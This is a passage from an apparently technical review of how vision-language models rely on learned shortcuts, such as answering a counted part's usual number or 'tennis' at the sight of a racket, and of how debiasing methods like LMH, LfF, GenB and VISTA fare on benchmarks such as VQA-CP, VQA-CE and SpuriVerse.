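The open model Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the usual pictures but did slightly worse than average on the altered ones. A high score on usual pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model counts what is in the picture.

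Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' option to reason before answering, except when studying its effect. They tested reasoning on four open models, and it raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.8 points. The paper doesn't show how much reasoning would help GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5.

The average of 49.5% also can't be compared with the earlier 2.12% to measure progress, because CounterCount covers many parts besides legs and often makes larger changes. It also offers four possible answers, so guessing at random would score 25%.

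The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, while each model answered alone. A majority can be right even when many individuals are wrong. If each person independently had a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time. The 97.5% figure shows that the pictures have clear answers, but individuals may have done worse.

### Whether the errors come from counting badly

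A model could also fail on a three-tailed cat because it counts badly. Alzahrani and colleagues reply that the errors follow a pattern. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If the models had picked among the three wrong options at random, the usual number would have made up about a third.

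But when people and models miscount, they are usually off by only one or two, and the usual number is often that close to the correct one. A model that miscounted five legs as four would appear to follow the rule. The 77% therefore probably overestimates how many errors come from prior knowledge.

The direction of the change provides better evidence. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the editing had removed a part, but only 22% to 36% of the time when it had added parts. Random miscounting wouldn't produce such a difference. A general tendency to count one too many could, and the high accuracy on usual pictures doesn't rule that out, because a model can get those right without counting. But accuracy was also low when the part was missing altogether, and overcounting is a less plausible explanation there because there is nothing to overcount.

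Counting ability still matters, since accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the usual pictures didn't fall as the number rose, which is consistent with models recalling the number. Models may count when counting is easy and give the usual number when it is hard. Kervadec and colleagues' results on rare answers could have a similar explanation, that models rely on frequent answers when they can't see something clearly.

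The evidence on model size is mixed. In CounterCount, larger models did better on the altered pictures in every open family except Gemma-3. *Vision Language Models are Biased* found signs that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse. They gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller versions.

### Which part of the question and picture triggers the usual answer

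CounterCount's questions normally include the subject's name, so the word "parrot" alone could be enough to produce the answer "two" for its legs. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names with general terms, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy and the share of usual answers hardly changed. So for most of these errors, the picture is enough to identify the subject, and the question only needs to specify which part to count.

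*Vision Language Models are Biased* found that writing the subject's name in the altered picture, such as "Adidas" next to a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

If models give the usual answer because they recognize the subject, making the subject harder to recognize should help them count correctly. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8 points. The effect is small, possibly because a sharp leg can still reveal that the blurred shape above it is a bird.

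*Vision Language Models are Biased* reports a much larger effect from removing the background. Average accuracy across the seven subjects rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. This supports the idea that context triggers the usual answer. However, removing the car around a logo also leaves less of the image to search, so some of the gain may come from the counted parts being easier to find.

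### Missing or unused visual information

These results don't show which part of the model fails to account for the extra leg. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses them to produce the answer. The encoder might not represent the extra leg, or it might represent the leg but the language model might not use that information.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested the encoders with linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on an encoder's output. The classifier predicted the number of legs correctly 95.26% of the time, which suggests that the encoders preserve this information. The result can't come from the five main models, because probing requires access to the encoder and their developers don't provide it. A classifier trained on edited pictures might also detect traces of the editing instead of the legs themselves.

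Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention two models gave to the altered part. Qwen3-VL-8B gave it 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and Gemma-3-4B gave it 19.6% more. This correlation alone does not show that the extra attention led to correct answers, since a large and clearly visible tail might both attract attention and be easier to count.

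They therefore changed the attention directly. Before the model converts its attention scores *z* into weights, they replaced the scores for the altered part with

$$\tilde{z} = z + \log \alpha$$

The weights depend on the exponential of the scores, so this multiplies the altered part's weight by *α* relative to the rest. With *α* = 2, an altered part that had half the weight of an unaltered one would end up with the same weight. Some versions also hid the rest of the picture from the selected parts of the model.

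This raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. The change adds no information to the picture, so the models must already have had some information they weren't using. However, Alzahrani and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for each model, which favors settings that scored well by luck. They call the result an upper bound for this reason. If each setting randomly switched 40 of the 554 answers between right and wrong, the best of 12 independent settings would gain almost two points by chance.

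Adding a warning to the prompt that some pictures had been altered, with an instruction to count only what was visible, had a similar effect. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%. If the encoder processes the picture separately from the prompt, the warning can't improve how it encodes the legs, so this gain also suggests that some of the information was available.

Blurring, the warning and the attention change each close about a tenth or less of the 42.1-point gap between usual and altered pictures. The experiments support the claim that models don't use some of what their encoders represent, but they don't show that this explains most of the errors.

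There is also some evidence that the problem begins in the encoder, at least for recognizing objects. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect objects from an encoder's output. The classifiers did about six points worse on average when the usual cue was absent, even though no language model was involved. But the classifiers learned from photographs in which the cue and the object often appeared together, so they could have learned to use the cue even if the encoder represented the two separately. The size of the gap did depend on the training data.

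### Questions about things that aren't there

In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer closed models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on "out-of-context" questions. These are questions that can't be answered from the picture, and the correct response is to say so. The term doesn't refer here to familiar objects in unusual places, such as a hydrant in a warehouse.

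The category closest to these rules is "visual false premises". An invented example is the question "What color is the racket?" about a picture with no racket. The score averages how often a model declines to answer and how well it explains why.

| Score on false premises (%) | Yes-or-no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.00 | 14.25 | 6.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.75 | 5.25 | 35.00 |
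| Gemma-4-26B | 66.25 | 28.50 | 86.50 |

Low scores could mean that a model answers as if the object is there because the rest of the scene suggests it. They could equally mean that it does so because the question implies the object is there, or that it tends to choose one of the options it was given. The same model's scores differ widely between formats, which suggests that the format has a large effect. MMOOC can't show whether a model relies on a multimodal rule, because it doesn't compare scenes that make the missing object likely with scenes that don't. A version that asked about the racket's color both on an empty tennis court and in an empty kitchen could test this.

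### Rules without support or confidence

Researchers could compare UpDown's answers with rules mined from its own training questions. Nobody seems to have mined the training data of current vision-language models this way, so the support and confidence of the rules in these tests are unknown. Researchers instead infer the rules from how the models behave. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does the same for image search, inferring a model's associations from the pictures it ranks highest.

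We can't tell from a model's answers alone where it learned a rule. A model might answer "four" for a five-legged puma because it saw many pictures of pumas, because it read that pumas have four legs, or both. *Vision Language Models are Biased* also found errors that don't depend on a familiar subject. It used invented grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one altered cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that fit the pattern 43.45% of the time and the correct number only 22.44% of the time. They couldn't have learned those answers as facts about the world, so they must have picked up the pattern from the picture.

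A model with public training data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often hydrants appear with roads in its training images, do the same for other objects and cues, and check whether SpurLens finds larger gaps for pairs that appear together more often. If it did, they could train a second model on data where those pairs appear together less often and see whether its gaps were smaller.

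## Attempts to reduce reliance on these rules

Most of the methods later tested on VQA-CE were designed to weaken language priors, not rules that involve objects. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced one of the best known, LMH. LMH combines a main model, which receives the image and the question, with a frozen bias model, which receives only the question type. The bias model is a table of how often each answer is correct for each question type in the training data.

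If *p* is the main model's prediction and *b* the bias model's, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g \log b)$$

For each example, the main model computes a number *g* that sets how much the bias prediction *b* counts. Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction fits the correct answers, and a penalty discourages it from setting *g* to zero. The VQA version applies the same method to each answer's score separately, because several answers can earn credit. At test time, researchers discard *b* and use only the main model's prediction *p*.

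Suppose *g* is 1 and the bias model gives "tennis" 60%, "baseball" 30% and "soccer" 10%. If the main model gives each answer a third, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. When "tennis" is correct, the loss is 0.51, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so training pushes the main model less strongly toward that answer. The loss rises to 2.30 when "soccer" is correct, and the push toward the correct answer is stronger.

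### Why this leaves the racket rule in place

A bias model that never receives the image gives the same prediction for the same question, whether the picture shows a racket or a bat. It can't represent a rule that depends on that difference, so the main model still has to learn the rule to fit the training data.

In the earlier invented counts, "tennis" was correct for 36% of the "what sport" questions and for 98% of those with a racket in the picture. With *g* at 1 and all other sports lumped together as one answer, the main model's odds for "tennis" when there is a racket must be

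$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \div \frac{0.36}{0.64} \approx 87$$

The resulting probability is 98.9%, slightly higher than the 98% in the data. The bias model makes "tennis" less likely than the other sports, so the main model has to compensate. Removing the language prior can therefore strengthen the link between the racket and the answer.

### Large gains on VQA-CP, small ones on VQA-CE

Dancette and colleagues applied seven methods to UpDown, five of which are shown in the table. RUBi uses a question-only network to weaken the training signal from questions whose wording already gives away the answer. CSS adds training examples with important words or objects masked, and RandImg pairs questions with random pictures. LfF doesn't specifically target language priors. The models were trained on VQA-CP's own training set for the VQA-CP column and on VQA v2 for the other columns.

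| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-CE easy questions | All VQA v2 validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 39.74 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 63.52 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 61.88 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 61.15 |
| LfF | 39.49 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 63.57 |
| LMH + CSS | 58.95 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 53.55 |
| RandImg | 55.37 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 63.34 |

LMH with CSS gained 19 points on VQA-CP but less than half a point on the counterexamples, and its overall accuracy on VQA v2 fell by 9.97 points. Some loss on the easy questions is acceptable, because a model that stopped following the rules would lose correct answers that it had only guessed. But LMH with CSS lost the equivalent of about 21,600 correct answers on the easy questions and gained about 285 on the counterexamples.

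The small gains also vary between versions of the test. When Dancette and colleagues rebuilt it with COCO's object annotations, the gain from LMH with CSS became a loss of 0.50 points. On the first version of VQA, RandImg scored 0.62 points below UpDown on the counterexamples. Only LfF improved both the counterexample score and overall accuracy in every version, by at most 0.43 points.

The gains may be small because the methods do not reduce UpDown's reliance on the mined rules, or because many of the counterexamples are simply hard questions.

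### How methods exploited VQA-CP

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues, who also introduced RandImg, criticized how researchers were using VQA-CP. According to Si and colleagues' summary, the main criticism is that methods can exploit the known reversal of frequent answers between training and test. If "no" is the usual training answer for a type of question, a model can do well by mostly answering "yes", without using the picture any better.

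The breakdown by answer type in Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering*, fits this diagnosis.

| Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) | Yes-or-no | Number | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 42.46 | 11.93 | 45.09 |
| RUBi | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 |
| LMH | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
| RandImg | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
| CSS | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |

RandImg doubled UpDown's accuracy on yes-or-no questions but slightly lowered it on questions with other answers, such as sports and colors. A model can get a yes-or-no question right just by avoiding the usual answer, because only one alternative remains, while a question about a sport still has dozens of possible answers. Better use of the image could also improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so this pattern doesn't prove that a method gained only by reversing the answers.

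Another complaint is that researchers often used the test set to decide which version of a model to keep, because VQA-CP has no validation set. Si and colleagues measured the effect of this practice on VQA-VS with SSL, a method that uses an extra training task to balance the data. SSL beat UpDown by 0.24 points on average when they selected models on the out-of-distribution tests, but scored 1.18 points lower when they used ordinary validation data.

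Teney and colleagues also objected that researchers retrained their models on VQA v2 before reporting ordinary accuracy. The two published scores therefore come from separately trained models and do not show whether one model could achieve both.

### The same methods on VQA-VS

VQA-VS leaves the training answers in their natural proportions, so reversing those proportions doesn't improve a model's score. On the benchmark's nine out-of-distribution tests, UpDown averaged 46.80% and LMH 45.85%. LMH lowered accuracy on the in-distribution test from 65.20% to 56.89%.

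LMH improved accuracy on the question-type test, the one closest to its bias model, but only from 32.43% to 33.36%. On the three tests that combine an object with question words, it scored between 0.3 and 3.2 points below UpDown. Si and colleagues also tried a variant whose bias model receives the whole question, which helped slightly on every test involving keywords. Another variant, with an image-only bias model, was worse than UpDown on all nine tests. Neither variant's bias model receives both the question and the image, so neither can represent a rule that combines them.

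Si and colleagues also varied the strength of LPF, which reduces learning from examples with frequent answers. The stronger setting raised the score on VQA-CP, whose test reverses the frequent answers, from 52.07% to 55.67%. But it lowered the average on the VQA-VS tests, which don't reverse them, from 45.03% to 43.31%. UpDown without LPF did better on VQA-VS than either setting.

LXMERT averaged 53.70% without any method for reducing reliance on these rules, well above every modified version of UpDown. However, its pretraining may have included many of the test questions.

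### Methods that don't name the bias in advance

LfF, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020), trains two networks on the same inputs. The first concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which should make it learn shortcuts. The second gives more weight to examples on which the first does badly. If the losses of the two networks on an example are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2}$$

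On a typical tennis question, the first network's loss might be 0.1 and the second's 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.2. On the question about the soccer field behind a racket, the losses might be 3 and 1, which gives a weight of 0.75. Because both networks receive the image, the first can learn the racket rule and the second can learn from exceptions to that rule.

The method needs exceptions to learn from. The racket rule has only 13 counterexamples in training, and giving them more weight doesn't make them more varied. Mislabeled questions also produce high losses, so LfF may give them extra weight too. These problems could plausibly explain why LfF gains only 0.36 points on VQA-CE, but nobody seems to have tested this.

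GenB, proposed by Cho and colleagues, trains a bias model to imitate the main model's answers. The bias model receives the question, but a network generates its image features from random noise. The bias model learns from the correct answers and the main model's predictions. Another network learns to tell the two models' answers apart, and the bias model learns to produce answers that this network can't distinguish from the main model's.

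The main model then trains on adjusted answers. If *y* is the original label for an answer, between 0 and 1, and *s* is the bias model's raw score for it, the new label is

$$y' = \min\left(1,\ 2y \cdot \sigma(-2ys)\right)$$

where *σ* is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a fully correct answer with a bias score of 0, the new label is 1. With a bias score of 2, it is about 0.04. The main model therefore learns to give "tennis" almost no credit when the bias model confidently predicts it, even though "tennis" is correct.

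That may explain why GenB scored 68.15% on the easy questions, 8.5 points below UpDown. GenB scored 34.80% on the counterexamples, the best of the UpDown-based methods in the comparison but less than a point above UpDown. Its overall accuracy was 57.87%. It did better on GQA-OOD, where it raised accuracy on rare answers from 42.13% to 45.63% and also improved on frequent ones.

GenB's bias model never learned from real pictures, although it receives them while the main model trains. Cho and colleagues describe its attention to them as random, so it is unlikely to have learned that a racket goes with tennis. A second copy of UpDown, trained on real pictures and questions, could have learned this. With that copy as the bias model, the main model scored 52.47% on VQA-CP, compared with 56.68% with a question-only bias model and 59.15% with GenB's. VQA-CP doesn't test for the racket rule, so this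 comparison can't show whether a bias model with both inputs would help against such rules.

Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, target biases that combine the question and the image. In their example, LXMERT gives the wrong color for a toaster in a picture that also shows a coffee mug. They assume that shortcuts are the simplest features that predict the answers, so they compress a trained model's features until only simple ones remain. One of their methods subtracts these simple features from the original features, and the other gives less weight to features that resemble the simple ones.

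This improved LXMERT by up to 2.2 points on VQA-CP and 2.5 on GQA-OOD, but neither test isolates rules that combine question words with objects in the image. The assumption about simplicity is also questionable, because the right way to answer "Is there a dog?" is simply to check whether the picture contains a dog.

### The method and the model beneath it

Some of the highest published VQA-CE scores come from *Correlation Information Bottleneck*, which changes how researchers fine-tune a pretrained model. It builds on a general objective,

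$$I(Y;T) - \beta\, I(X;T)$$

where *X* is the input, *T* the model's internal representation and *Y* the answer. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the answer, and the second penalizes it for keeping information about the input in general. In most of the experiments, *β* is 0.0001. The full method splits the second term into parts for the image and the question and rewards agreement between their representations.

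This objective doesn't distinguish shortcuts from knowledge. A racket helps predict "tennis" in the training data, so the first term favors keeping information about it. The penalty should mainly remove details that don't help predict any answer.

The table compares four of the nine pretrained models with and without the method.

| Accuracy on VQA-CE (%) | Counterexamples: without / with | Easy questions: without / with |
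|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 38.91 / 41.24 | 80.96 / 82.96 |
| UNITER | 40.64 / 42.03 | 81.75 / 82.48 |
| BEiT-3 | 47.15 / 50.38 | 84.44 / 85.92 |
| LXMERT | 53.61 / 57.14 | 87.63 / 89.21 |

The paper compares these results with those of methods built on UpDown and concludes that its own method is more effective against shortcuts. Most of the difference comes from the pretrained models. BEiT-3 with the method scores 16.5 points above UpDown on the counterexamples, but BEiT-3 alone scores 13.2 points above it. The method adds 3.2 points. LXMERT's scores are the highest but the least reliable, again because its pretraining data overlaps with the test.

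A gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is still larger than any of the UpDown-based methods achieved. However, all nine models also improved on the easy questions. They gained more percentage points on the counterexamples, but had more room to improve there. BEiT-3's errors fell by about 6% on the counterexamples and 10% on the easy questions, and the other eight models' errors also fell by a larger percentage on the easy questions. The results fit a general improvement in accuracy at least as well as a reduction in shortcut learning.

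### Balancing words and objects

Researchers could try to remove the rules from the data instead of changing the training method. The racket rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image shows a racket. It is right on 654 of its 667 matches in the training data. To bring its confidence down to 50%, researchers would have to add 641 matching questions with answers other than "tennis".

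Many of the new questions would probably ask about something in the background. A model could then learn a longer rule that answers "soccer" when the question also contains "background" and the picture also shows grass. Balancing that rule would require more questions, and so on. Patil and colleagues add that this kind of data augmentation requires knowing the biases in advance.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about combinations of words also applies here. Researchers could balance the racket rule with pictures of tennis players in front of soccer fields. But when a picture shows a racket, a net and a court, and the question asks what the player is doing, hardly any realistic examples have an answer other than "tennis". If researchers removed the tennis examples instead, the model would lose the evidence it needs to recognize a tennis match.

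Balancing a dataset even for rackets alone would remove the link between rackets and "tennis", which is a sensible default answer when the picture shows little else. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore prefer richer context to complete balance. They also suggest relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets and more on models that need few or no examples of the task.

### Warnings and further training for vision-language models

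Current vision-language models fit that last suggestion, and researchers can also tell them to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on SpuriVerse. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned it about misleading features and told it to describe them, then answer without relying on them.

| Accuracy (%) | Pictures with a misleading cue: direct question | Step by step | Warning | Ordinary questions: direct question | Warning |
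|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.90 | 48.39 | 58.06 | 80.48 | 78.55 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 29.84 | 38.23 | 52.50 | 69.60 | 69.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.77 | 48.79 | 56.94 | 70.24 | 72.18 |

The warning raised accuracy on these pictures by 15 to 23 points, though Yang and colleagues call the improvement moderate. It lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most two points, so the models weren't just rejecting whichever answer seemed most obvious, which would have lowered it more. Even with the warning, all three models were still much less accurate on these pictures than on ordinary questions.

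Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues split the 124 correlations so that none of those in the test appeared in training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Further training on | Original questions with new correlations (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.20 | 81.20 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.40 | 79.84 |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 45.60 | 81.36 |
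| Generated SpuriVerse pictures | 78.40 | 67.20 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.80 | 74.48 |

Training on the generated pictures raised accuracy on unseen correlations by 43 points but lowered it on ordinary questions by 14. For Llama-3.2-11B, the gain was 38 points and the drop was 17. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general ability to ignore misleading cues, and that the drop on ordinary questions shows how much they normally depend on shortcuts.

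The model could also have learned a new shortcut. Every generated picture contains a cue that suggests a wrong answer, so a model can do well in training by avoiding the answer that the most prominent cue suggests. This would work on the held-out correlations, which have the same structure, but fail on ordinary questions, where the most prominent cue usually suggests the right answer. The shortcut resembles reversing the frequent answers on VQA-CP. Adding ordinary questions to the training data should weaken it, and doing so did reduce both the gain and the loss.

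The position of the correct answer may also have contributed to the gain. Ye, Li and colleagues report in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) that option B is correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. If the fine-tuning data kept that order, a model that learned only to choose B would score above 60% on similar questions without using the picture, and it would do worse elsewhere. Always choosing B probably wouldn't be enough to reach 78.40%. Shuffling the options and repeating the training would show how much of the gain remains. The test is also small, since a fifth of 124 correlations gives only about 25 original questions.

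### Separating perception from reasoning

Ye and colleagues shuffled the options in their own experiments. Their system, VISTA, restricts what visual information reaches the part that chooses the answer. It has two models:

- **A text-only language model** receives the question and plans how to answer it. It never receives the picture.
- **A vision-language model** receives the picture and one simple query at a time, such as "Is the mug red?" It doesn't receive the original question or the earlier queries, and it must reject queries that call for interpretation.

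In one SpuriVerse question about whether some men are assembling parts of a building, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" on its own, apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA generated a question about what the men were doing and correctly answered "no".

Ye and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 641 questions, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision-language model. SeedBench contains ordinary questions about everyday scenes.

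| Accuracy (%) | SpuriVerse | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 37.50 | 75.31 |
| Alone, asked to reason step by step | 47.42 | 77.60 |
| Alone, after reinforcement learning | 44.52 | 77.96 |
| VISTA before training | 46.29 | 68.86 |
| VISTA after training | 53.79 | 76.40 |

VISTA's headline improvement is 16.29 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which requires no second model or training, provides 9.92 of those points, so VISTA's advantage over that simpler approach is 6.37 points. Unlike the fine-tuned models, VISTA kept its accuracy on ordinary questions. With Llama-3.2 as the vision-language model, VISTA improved on that model alone by 6.77 points.

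Ye and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for limiting the visual information. They bound the expected gap between a model's loss in training and on new data by

$$\sqrt{2\,T \log |\Sigma|}$$

where *T* is the number of queries and |Σ| the number of possible replies, including a rejection. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. Even with one query and two possible replies, the bound is about 1.18. It therefore guarantees nothing, and the case for VISTA rests on the experiments.

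The restriction doesn't remove the racket rule either. The language model can send a query about whether there is a racket, receive the reply "yes" and answer "tennis", because it has learned the connection from text. The vision-language model may also rely on a rule when it answers a simple query, such as reporting a fork because it detects a plate. VISTA adds a written record of the queries, so a reader could check whether any query for the soccer field question was about the background.
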